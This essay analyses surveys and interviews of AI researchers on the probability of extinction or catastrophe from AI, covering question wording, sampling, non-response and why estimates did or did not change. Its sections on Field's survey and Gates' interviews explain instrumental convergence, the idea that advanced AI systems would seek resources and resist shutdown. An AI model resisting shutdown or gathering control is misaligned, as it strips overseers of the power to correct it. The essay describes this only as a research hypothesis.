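People asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median of 10%, while people asked about extinction from AI in general gave 5%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Nobody contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version of the question. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A few words in the question therefore doubled the median, whereas it didn't change over the year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

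AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Grace wrote that the results "should be out soon" in reply to a forum user looking for newer evidence (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), and her October 2025 reply to critics still listed them as coming. They don't seem to have appeared since, so the latest public figures in the series are three years old.

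Support among AI researchers for slowing AI development may have grown since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. These results show a trend only if the questions and samples are comparable. Researchers may also want a slower pace because of concerns about jobs or misinformation, without thinking extinction is more likely than before.

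### How steady is the 5%?

People like round numbers, and a great many respondents answered exactly 5%. AI Impacts calculated that both medians would still be 5% even if the least worried 5% of people had quit the survey before the end and the least worried 5% of those remaining had skipped the direct question about extinction. The true medians would then be what now look like the 47.5th percentile on the long-run question and the 45th on the direct one. Grace uses this to show that people who dropped out can't have affected the result much. The clustering at 5% also means that opinion could move a fair amount without changing the median.

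On the long-run question, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome did fall, from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of people who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. By that measure, researchers became less concerned in the year when the public began to worry. On the direct question about extinction, however, the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. Only 149 people answered that version in 2022, so the standard error of the change is about 1.9 percentage points. The difference is too small to count as a detected change, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4.

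In 2019, another team, Zhang and colleagues, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and asked about the same five outcomes. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%, as Grace and colleagues report. In date order, the four medians are therefore 5%, 2%, 5% and 5%. Researchers may have been less worried in 2019, but it is at least as likely that small differences in the questionnaire or the sample produced the dip. In odds, 5% is about 2.6 times 2%. If two surveys of similar groups can differ by that factor for no obvious reason, a smaller change from one year to the next is weak evidence that opinion has shifted.

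The better-supported changes since 2016 are in researchers' hopes and priorities. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely good outcome was 20% in 2016 and in Zhang and colleagues' survey, but 10% in 2022 and 2023. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Both changes came almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. AI researchers seem to have become less hopeful and more in favor of precautions, without thinking the worst outcome more likely.

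### Why did the date move but not the risk?

Researchers' estimate of when high-level machine intelligence would have an even chance of existing moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after shifting by one year in the previous six. We might expect experts who think far more powerful AI will arrive much sooner to be more worried about it.

These forecasts are fragile, but question format can't explain the fall in the date, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of formats in both years. In 2023, when the survey named a probability and asked how many years it would take to reach it, the even-chance date was 17 years away. When it named a number of years and asked for the probability, the date was 34 years away. Even the later date was closer than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years, and the drop was statistically significant among people who answered in the same format. Another sign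 of fragility is that researchers put the automation of all occupations about 70 years later than the automation of all tasks, though it's hard to see how machines could do every task and still be unable to do some jobs.

The short-range forecasts moved much less. For 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or winning at poker, the expected date moved one year earlier on average. It moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11.

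The wording of the questions probably explains much of the mismatch. In the long-run question, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and the main extinction question has no deadline, so people could expect it sooner without changing either answer or contradicting themselves. Suppose someone thinks that such machines, whenever they arrive, will bring a 5% chance of catastrophe. If this person's estimate of the chance that they arrive by 2050 rises from 40% in 2022 to 55% in 2023, the risk of catastrophe from machines that arrive by 2050 rises from 2% to 2.75%, but the risk over all time stays at 5%. The version of the extinction question with a 100-year limit could have picked up some of this effect, but AI Impacts first used it in 2023, so there are no earlier answers to compare.

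The news may also have had little bearing on the danger. ChatGPT was strong evidence that AI was advancing quickly, but much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI will destroy us, because a successful chatbot is roughly as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Researchers' other answers fit this explanation. They changed their estimates of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, but hardly changed their estimates of what would happen next. In AI Impacts surveys since 2016, the median chance that technological progress becomes explosive within two years of high-level machine intelligence has been 20% every time, and the median chance that AI becomes vastly better than humans at all professions within those two years has stayed at 10%.

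There is still a good argument that advanced AI is riskier if it arrives earlier, because that leaves less time to make it safe and to adapt laws and institutions. A researcher who accepted this in 2023 might also have been reassured that governments in the US, UK and EU began to work on AI regulation that year, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The surveys can't show whether this happened, because respondents didn't have to give reasons for their probabilities.

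### Different people each time

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey. The 2023 respondents had spent a median of five years in their main area of AI, so about half of them weren't yet working in it at the time of the 2016 survey. Comparing results from 2016 to 2023 therefore largely means comparing one generation of researchers with the next.

The median could therefore stay the same even if many individuals changed their estimates. In a hypothetical field of 100 people, everyone puts the risk at 5%. Seven years later, 60 have left and the remaining 40 have doubled their estimates to 10%. Sixty newcomers have arrived, of whom 20 say 5% and 40 say 1%. The median is still 5%, although everyone who stayed became more worried. With different newcomers, the median could also have stayed at 5% if everyone who stayed had become less worried.

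Grace and colleagues could check whether expanding from two venues to six had distorted the comparison. In 2023, respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to those of the other respondents. This rules out the added venues as a source of distortion, but not turnover within each venue.

The surveys contain one indirect clue about how individuals' estimates change. The researchers asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, with options from "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal" ("This has been a particular interest of mine"). On the extinction questions, Grace and colleagues found a median estimate of 9% among those who had thought about these impacts a lot or a great deal, and 5% among those who had thought about them a little or very little.

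The difference is a factor of 1.9 in odds, which is modest for people separated by years of interest in a subject. Evidence strong enough to move someone from 1% to 5% would change their odds by a factor nearly three times as large. On the long-run question, both groups gave a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. The region where people had studied as undergraduates mattered about as much as how hard they had thought about the subject. Graduates of Asian universities gave a median of 10% for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 5% for graduates of European and North American universities.

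We also can't infer from the 9% how thinking about a risk affects a person's estimate of it. Grace and colleagues point out that some people think about a risk because it already worries them.

### Did the worried answer more often?

Most people invited to the 2023 survey (85%) did not take part. One of them was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he had read the questions and declined to answer them because many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics did the same, the respondents would be more worried than specialists as a whole.

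Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also ignored her invitation, in her case because she doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey would attract junior people and people eager to be heard. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors tend to be more interested in present harms.

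Mitchell was partly right about who answers. Grace and colleagues looked up samples of people who had and hadn't responded, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66% and people in industry 61%. But seniority had little effect on people's answers about extremely bad outcomes, and people in industry and academia gave the same median for extinction, so correcting for those two imbalances would hardly change the result. Asian researchers were also somewhat less likely to respond, and since people who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates, that imbalance probably lowered the overall estimates.

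Selection by opinion is harder to measure. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people couldn't have known that extinction would come up. About 15% of those who opened the survey and looked at the questions left without answering any. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Almost everyone who answered one question went on to finish. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey for their reasons. Only 12 responded, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected from such research.

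In its reply to critics, AI Impacts relies most on the respondents who had barely thought about the subject. People who can't remember considering superhuman AI are unlikely to have joined a survey to warn about it. Their median estimate was also 5%, so removing every respondent who was already strongly worried about AI would not change the overall median.

This is a good answer to the charge that alarmists flooded the survey, but a weaker one to Dietterich, who worries about the sceptics who stayed away. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%. If only 48% of the people who never replied would have done the same, then fewer than half of all those invited would hold that view, and the true median would be below 5%. A ten-point difference between people who answer surveys and people who don't is quite believable. The median might still be 3% or 4%,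 though, which is an alarming chance of human extinction for people to assign to a technology they build. Bringing it close to zero would take a far larger difference.

If, as the defence holds, people who have scarcely thought about the question give the same median as the full sample, the 5% depends little on respondents' expertise. AI Impacts has made a good case that the figure represents what AI researchers would say if asked, but that doesn't mean they have analysed the question much. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carefully assessed the risk. Grace broadly accepts that the forecasts are unreliable. She thinks they matter mainly because many people used to assume that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously.

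### Did the questions lead people on?

Dietterich also complained that AI Impacts told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. That assumption can inflate an estimate. A researcher who sees a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5% chance of disaster if they do, should put the overall risk from them at 2.5%.

But the direct questions about extinction don't include that assumption, and the general version of those questions also produced a median of 5%. The remaining objection is that people reached them after many other questions about superhuman machines, which could have made such machines seem more certain to arrive. Grace replies that half of the respondents considered everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

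Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He complained to Scientific American that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. More detail would improve the risk analysis but probably wouldn't lower the estimates, since the version of the question that came closest to naming a mechanism, human inability to control AI, produced the highest ones.

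A survey can also make a danger prominent just by mentioning it. Finding out what researchers worry about without a prompt requires an open question. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked one in a survey published in 2025, and few of the researchers who answered mentioned existential risk.

This can be consistent with the AI Impacts results, because the same person could easily give both answers. Someone who thinks that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of flooding the internet with lies may well write about the lies. AI Impacts' own respondents had similar priorities when they rated 11 possible harms. In 2023, 86% thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh. Grace acknowledges that AI researchers commonly seem more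 concerned about other problems than about extinction. The two kinds of question aren't interchangeable, because people answer an open question with what comes to mind first, but when asked for a probability they rate a possibility they have just been reminded of.

The London survey has weaknesses too. It covered roughly 4,250 people, about 53% more than the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but its response rate was only 4%, which leaves more doubt about the views of people who didn't respond than the AI Impacts survey's 15%. AI Impacts, which is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, also criticises the team for choosing whom to invite in a way that outsiders can't check, and for apparently excluding 20% of completed questionnaires.

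Asking people whether they agree with a statement gives yet another picture. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of researchers who publish at computational linguistics conferences, in which 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who agreed may have had a 1% chance in mind, and some who disagreed may have thought 5% was too low to count as plausible, so the result doesn't show that more than a third of these researchers feared an AI catastrophe or that nearly two-thirds dismissed the idea.

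### What if AI progress is fast?

More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in regular waves. In the ninth wave, from May to June 2026, the institute asked about AI catastrophe under different assumptions about how quickly AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

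| Median expert's chance of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by five over the longer periods and by more than 12 up to 2030. In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because faster progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as much as a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and force governments to act.

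An expert's overall estimate depends on how likely they think each scenario is. If we ignore everything between slow and rapid, and write *w* for the chance of rapid progress, the overall chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 is

*w* × 10% + (1 − *w*) × 2%

| Chance of rapid progress | Overall chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 75% | 8% |
| 90% | 9.2% |

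This is only a rough guide, because the expert with the median answer for slow progress may not be the one with the median answer for rapid progress. But it shows that two people can agree completely on how dangerous each kind of future would be and still give overall estimates that differ threefold, because they disagree about how fast AI will advance. Predictions about pace are much easier to check, and by 2030 the two will know who was right, even if nobody yet knows whether the catastrophe is coming.

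The same arithmetic helps explain the AI Impacts puzzle. If the news of 2023 had convinced researchers that the chance of rapid progress was 50% instead of 25%, their overall estimate should have risen from 4% to 6%, based on the LEAP experts' figures. AI Impacts had only 149 answers to its main extinction question in 2022, too few to reliably detect a change of two percentage points, and a median at a popular round number might not have moved at all. So researchers could have become more worried because they learned that AI was coming faster, without the surveys showing a clear change.

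The experts also estimated AI's share of the risk of a global catastrophe. With rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Some who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If that view spreads, estimates of "AI risk" could rise because forecasters classify more pandemics and wars as AI disasters, even if they don't expect more people to die.

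Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about smaller AI disasters, although their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament was about an eighth of the AI experts' figure. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, the median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction evidently don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless. They seem much more doubtful than the AI experts that a deadly accident could escalate to human extinction.

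Because LEAP keeps a standing panel, it could show whether the same experts become more or less worried over the years, which cross-sectional surveys can't. It would need to repeat its catastrophe questions and match each person's answers. The institute's account of the ninth wave compares scenarios and groups of forecasters, but gives no earlier answers from the same people. The 2022 tournament and the 2023 project between worried and sceptical forecasters did question the same people about risk more than once, but the tournament did so over months and the project over weeks.

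### What happens when experts see each other's answers?

Delphi studies also follow individual experts. Participants give their estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and then estimate again. The method is supposed to let people learn from one another without a loud or famous colleague dominating the discussion.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination and fraud to weapons and loss of human control. Assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

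"Catastrophic" means something much milder here than it does for AI Impacts or LEAP, although the result sounds far more alarming than any of theirs. MIT's definition covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. A costly enough cyberattack would qualify even if nobody died. A million deaths is about 0.0125% of humanity, while LEAP's definition requires the deaths of at least 10%.

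The MIT figures still look high next to LEAP's estimates for smaller disasters. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. They aren't independent, since one event could count as a cyberattack, a security failure and a dangerous capability. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031, even though an event could qualify with only 50 deaths. The MIT and LEAP answers are compatible only if the 18 risks overlap enormously or intangible harms account for much of the MIT total. Part of the gap may also arise because MIT reports means and LEAP reports medians.

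The MIT panel also considered a scenario in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective steps against AI risks. The experts still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five kinds of risk, including dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks, and above 5% for all 24. They evidently thought such steps would help, but not enough to make the dangers small.

The findings that MIT highlights describe how large each risk is but don't compare the experts' first answers with their last, so they don't show whether seeing other people's estimates changed anyone's mind. Even if the answers drew closer together from round to round, the cause could be information or conformity. An expert who says 2%, sees a group median of 12% and moves to 8% may have reasoned that so many colleagues must know something, or may have disliked being the odd one out. A study could help separate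 these explanations by showing some experts only the group's numbers and others only its arguments. If the arguments changed people's estimates and the numbers alone didn't, conformity would be an unlikely explanation.

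## Do researchers who know AI safety arguments worry more?

Researchers who know AI safety arguments worry only slightly more, and it isn't clear that the arguments are the reason. The most direct evidence comes from a survey in which Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew AI safety ideas and what they believed about the risk.

Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had written papers for NeurIPS. About 100 were PhD students in machine learning, and roughly 20 were LinkedIn contacts. Field also wrote to AI safety researchers from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the study. They make up most of the safety researchers in the results.

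Respondents rated their knowledge of four machine-learning terms and four safety terms on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 meant they had never heard of the term, 1 that they had only heard of it, 3 that they knew a fair amount about it, and 4 that they knew it well.

| Safety term | Meaning | Scored 0 or 1 | Scored 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
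| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals whatever their main goal | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence matters most here because it is the usual explanation of why an AI system might be dangerous without anyone intending it. A system built to run a factory and one built to prove theorems would both achieve more with extra computing power and would achieve nothing if switched off, so both would have a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.

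Field's abstract gives 21% as the share of experts who had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but that figure counts only those who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, so the true share is higher. It is also fairly normal for experts not to know specialist terms. Field found that 41% barely knew Markov random fields, a topic from machine-learning textbooks.

People can also know an argument without knowing its name. Although 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. The familiarity scale therefore measures exposure to the AI safety literature better than exposure to the underlying idea.

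### Tools and agents

Field found that the answers formed two clusters, named "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent." People with the tool view tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. In the agent view, advanced systems will develop drives of their own, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People with the tool view tended to know less about safety research and to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

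These clusters of answers don't divide the experts neatly into two camps. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both.

The professions differed more clearly. Field scored agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

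| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
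| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups disagree least about whether self-preservation drives will emerge, the statement closest to instrumental convergence. They disagree much more about whether an off switch would work and how far away AGI is. An academic could accept that a very advanced system would resist shutdown and still not worry because they don't expect such a system in their lifetime.

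The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they almost certainly come from seven people. If one of the seven had strongly agreed that the risks are overstated instead of strongly disagreeing, the group's average would have been 0.57 points higher. The gap between the safety researchers and the academics is still unlikely to be due to chance. But most of the safety researchers had joined a fellowship about the dangers of AI, so their answers are weak evidence of how learning the arguments would affect anyone else.

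### How strong is the link?

Across the whole sample, people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which means the two answers shared about 5% of their variation (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

About 95% of the variance in answers to the "overstated" question is not associated with familiarity. The answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 points, so guessing the average for everybody would typically miss by that much. Knowing each person's familiarity would reduce the typical miss to 1.16 points. With 111 people, the true correlation between familiarity and answers could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40.

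The seven safety researchers alone could account for most of this correlation. They are about 8% of the people who seem to have stated a career, and their average on the "overstated" question is 1.3 standard deviations below the overall average. If they know the term well, as seems likely, they are roughly 1.6 standard deviations above average in familiarity. Their contribution would then be about 0.08 × 1.3 × 1.6 = 0.17 of the total 0.23. The link among ordinary AI researchers may therefore be very weak.

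Field also reports that 29% of people who knew instrumental convergence thought future AIs will be mere tools, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. But only about 23 people knew the term, so the gap would have closed if three of them had answered differently. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, where 15% of those who knew it thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

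### Why would knowledge and worry go together?

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. For example, a researcher who assumes that a misbehaving program can always be turned off could become more concerned after reading why a goal-directed system might prevent that. If this were the main explanation, teaching sceptics the arguments would make them less sceptical.

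Concern about AI may also lead people to read about it. People who are already uneasy will look for books and talks on the subject and pick up the vocabulary, while those who think the first article is silly won't read another and may never come across terms like coherent extrapolated volition. This would produce the same correlation between familiarity and concern even if no article had ever changed anyone's mind.

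A third trait could also produce both the knowledge and the worry. One candidate is a belief that AGI is near, which gives people a reason both to read safety research and to worry about the danger. Another is a taste for thought experiments. Field cites a distinction by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt between an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from the faults of existing systems, and a philosophy approach, which uses thought experiments to reason about very advanced systems. People who enjoy thought experiments are more likely both to know the safety literature and to find it convincing.

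The 2023 AI Impacts survey similarly found that researchers who had thought more about AI's consequences were more worried, though the cause is again unclear. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found the same link in AI Impacts' 2022 data, and found that researchers with at most five years of experience were more concerned than senior ones. Worry seems to rise with time spent thinking about AI's consequences but fall with time spent in the field, so "expertise" in general doesn't predict it.

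Differences in who responds to a survey can also create a correlation between knowing the safety arguments and worrying more. If sceptics who know the arguments well are tired of them and ignore surveys on the subject, sceptics will look less informed than they are. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

### Five minutes of reading

Random assignment avoids most of these problems, and Field used it in the before-and-after reading test. Each of the four passages took less than five minutes to read.

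One passage came from *Myths and Moonshine*, in which Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarises the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. Another came from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an influential warning mostly about technologies other than AI. The third was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The control group read a WIRED article about a new way to block malicious uses of AI.

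After reading, people were a little less inclined to call the risks overstated and a little more inclined to say researchers should be concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The warnings had much the same effect as the news article. Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible. Some complained in their comments about naive extrapolation from past trends, and one said there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

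Field takes the lack of change as support for the idea that experts hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. The test was much too small to support that. Only 87 people got past the reading, which leaves about 22 for each passage. By the usual standards (a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the smallest difference a comparison of two groups can reliably detect is

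2.8 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.85 standard deviations

On the "overstated" question, 0.85 standard deviations is a full point, equivalent to the average reader moving from neutral to disagreeing. Academics and safety researchers differ by 1.7 points there. A five-minute passage would have had to close about 60% of that gap for Field to be confident of detecting its effect.

Combining the three warnings and comparing them with the control lowers the smallest detectable effect to about 0.7 standard deviations. Using each person's earlier answer as a baseline could lower it to about 0.5 for a single passage, if people's answers before and after are highly correlated. But even 0.5 would be a big effect for a short text. To detect a more realistic effect of 0.2, Field would have needed nearly 400 people per passage.

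The choice of texts may also have hidden an effect, because the control group read an article about the malicious use of AI, which may have nudged their views in the same direction as the warnings. A five-point agreement scale, like the wide answer bins at Harvard, can fail to show even a tripling of someone's estimate.

### An hour of conversation

An argument is much more likely to persuade someone in a long conversation, because the listener can raise objections and hear the replies. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT. All but five had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

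Gates asked the researchers when very general AI systems might arrive, then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off (instrumental convergence). For each argument, 55 people said at some point that it was valid. At least 18 of those who discussed the first argument called it both valid and invalid at different times.

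The objections were mostly practical. Some researchers expected alignment problems to disappear during normal development, or thought testing would catch them. The most common replies to the shutdown argument were that nobody would design a system's objective that way, and that people or other AI systems would be watching.

During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people who gave an answer (41%) said they had changed their mind about something. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to do something new in their work.

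These numbers are high for a single conversation, but they overstate how many people the arguments persuaded. Gates tended not to ask interviewees whether they had changed their minds if they seemed very unlikely to have done so, especially if they seemed frustrated. If none of the remaining 39 had changed their minds, the share would be 25%. Gates' invitations didn't mention AI safety, which should have kept out some people with strong views on it, but few people accepted, and Gates says this biased the sample towards "friendly" people. Friendly people may be more likely to tell an interviewer that the conversation mattered to them.

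A bigger problem is that Gates asked whether beliefs had changed but not in which direction. Of the 19 people who had said during the interview that they hadn't changed their minds, 37% later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. People who had rejected the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than people who had accepted it. Some of them may have accepted it later, while others may have found the discussion interesting or worked out a better reason to disagree. Since nobody gave a probability, the interviews can't show whether the average researcher left more worried or less.

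Surprisingly, what interviewees said straight after hearing the arguments was a poor guide to what they did later. None of the 13 who had shown some interest in working on long-term safety reported doing anything new. All 12 who did report new actions had either said no to such work or not answered the question.

The coding of the interviews also had weaknesses, which are acknowledged in the analysis. One person labelled most of the answers, knowing who had given them, and nobody systematically checked the labels. With those cautions, interviewees who had already heard of AI alignment were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments, as were those at higher-ranked universities. Being at a higher-ranked university probably doesn't make someone a better judge of whether AI will resist shutdown. Researchers there may be more likely to have met people who take the danger seriously, or may differ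 in some other way that nobody measured.

Gates and Collin Burns then tested which introductions to AI safety researchers prefer. In a pilot study, 28 randomly chosen authors from leading machine-learning conferences read or watched several and rated how much they liked and agreed with each one and how informative it was. Steinhardt's essays ranked highest. Longer philosophical treatments by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which people already worried about AI tend to admire, ranked lowest. Participants wanted to hear from other AI researchers and wanted evidence from real systems rather than speculation.

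Gates and Burns measured whether researchers liked the texts, not whether the texts changed their minds, so the results don't establish that AI safety has been using the wrong messengers. Readers of the results pointed out that Steinhardt's essays barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. Researchers may have liked them best because there was less to disagree with. To find out what persuades people, Gates and Burns would have needed to ask each researcher to estimate the risk before and after reading.

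### The people who know the arguments best

People who work on AI risk full-time give high estimates, as we would expect if knowing the arguments raises estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Nine put it at 70% or more.

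The least worried leader answered 5%, the same as the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' surveys. The questions were worded slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain all of the gap between 5% and 25%, which is a 6.3-fold difference in odds.

The survey can't separate the effect of studying AI risk from the effect of who chooses to study it. Its results would look the same whether all 59 respondents had started at 5% and years of study had multiplied their odds by 6.3, or they had started at 25%, entered the field because of it, and learned nothing since that changed their minds. Most people don't give up other careers to work on a danger they consider negligible, and those who become less worried often leave. The organisers also chose whom to invite and published only the answers of people who consented. One critic argued that they had favoured a particular cluster of views within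 AI safety and presented the result as the opinion of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted that invitations reflected the event's focus on existential risk, but doubted that the reading sent out beforehand had influenced people much.

The spread of the answers is more informative than the median because it shows that knowing the arguments doesn't commit anyone to a particular number. The respondents have all known the arguments for years, yet their estimates run from 5% to 95%. That is a 361-fold difference in odds, larger than the gap between the median sceptic and the median worried participant in the 2023 project. Some of the spread comes from different interpretations of "disempowerment". One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still mattered in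 it.

### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds?

Surveys rarely record why someone's view changed, but two of the researchers who did most to create modern AI have explained why they changed their minds. Yoshua Bengio's experience, which he describes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, is close to a natural experiment because he encountered the safety arguments several years before he saw the capabilities.

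Bengio read a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that superhuman AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous. He says he understood the argument intellectually and became more aware of the risk, but reading the book "had not changed my fundamental belief" that AI research was on a good path. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and that society would benefit greatly from AI long before then.

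When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning, apparently from greater scale and more or better data rather than a new design. He had also spent over two years on a method that might supply the deliberate reasoning these systems lacked. His estimate of the time to human-level AI fell to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He read more about AI safety only after that, and concluded that nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable. Time reports that he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

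On this account, observed capabilities changed his mind and the book didn't, but the two affect different parts of the estimate. The risk over the next 20 years depends on the chance that human-level AI arrives in that time, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader saw a 5% chance of human-level AI within 20 years, and Russell's book raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, if it did arrive, from 5% to 20%. Their estimate of the overall risk would rise from 0.25% to 1%, which hardly anyone would notice. If ChatGPT later raised their estimate of the chance of arrival to 90%, the overall risk would jump to 18%, compared with 4.5% if they hadn't read the book.

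Surveys taken before and after the reader finished the book would have recorded a change of less than one percentage point, and the reader would remember ChatGPT as the turning point, even though the book's argument would account for three-quarters of the final estimate. This may be partly why short readings and talks seem to have so little effect on experts, since an argument about what powerful AI would do barely changes the estimate of someone who doesn't expect to see powerful AI.

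Bengio also offers an emotional explanation. He writes that he had been "looking the other way" because it is painful to think that one's life's work might do great harm, and that thinking of his young grandchild later made the danger impossible to dismiss. People reconstruct their reasons after the fact, so his account doesn't prove what caused the change. But he admits, against his own interest, that he understood a serious argument for years without acting on it.

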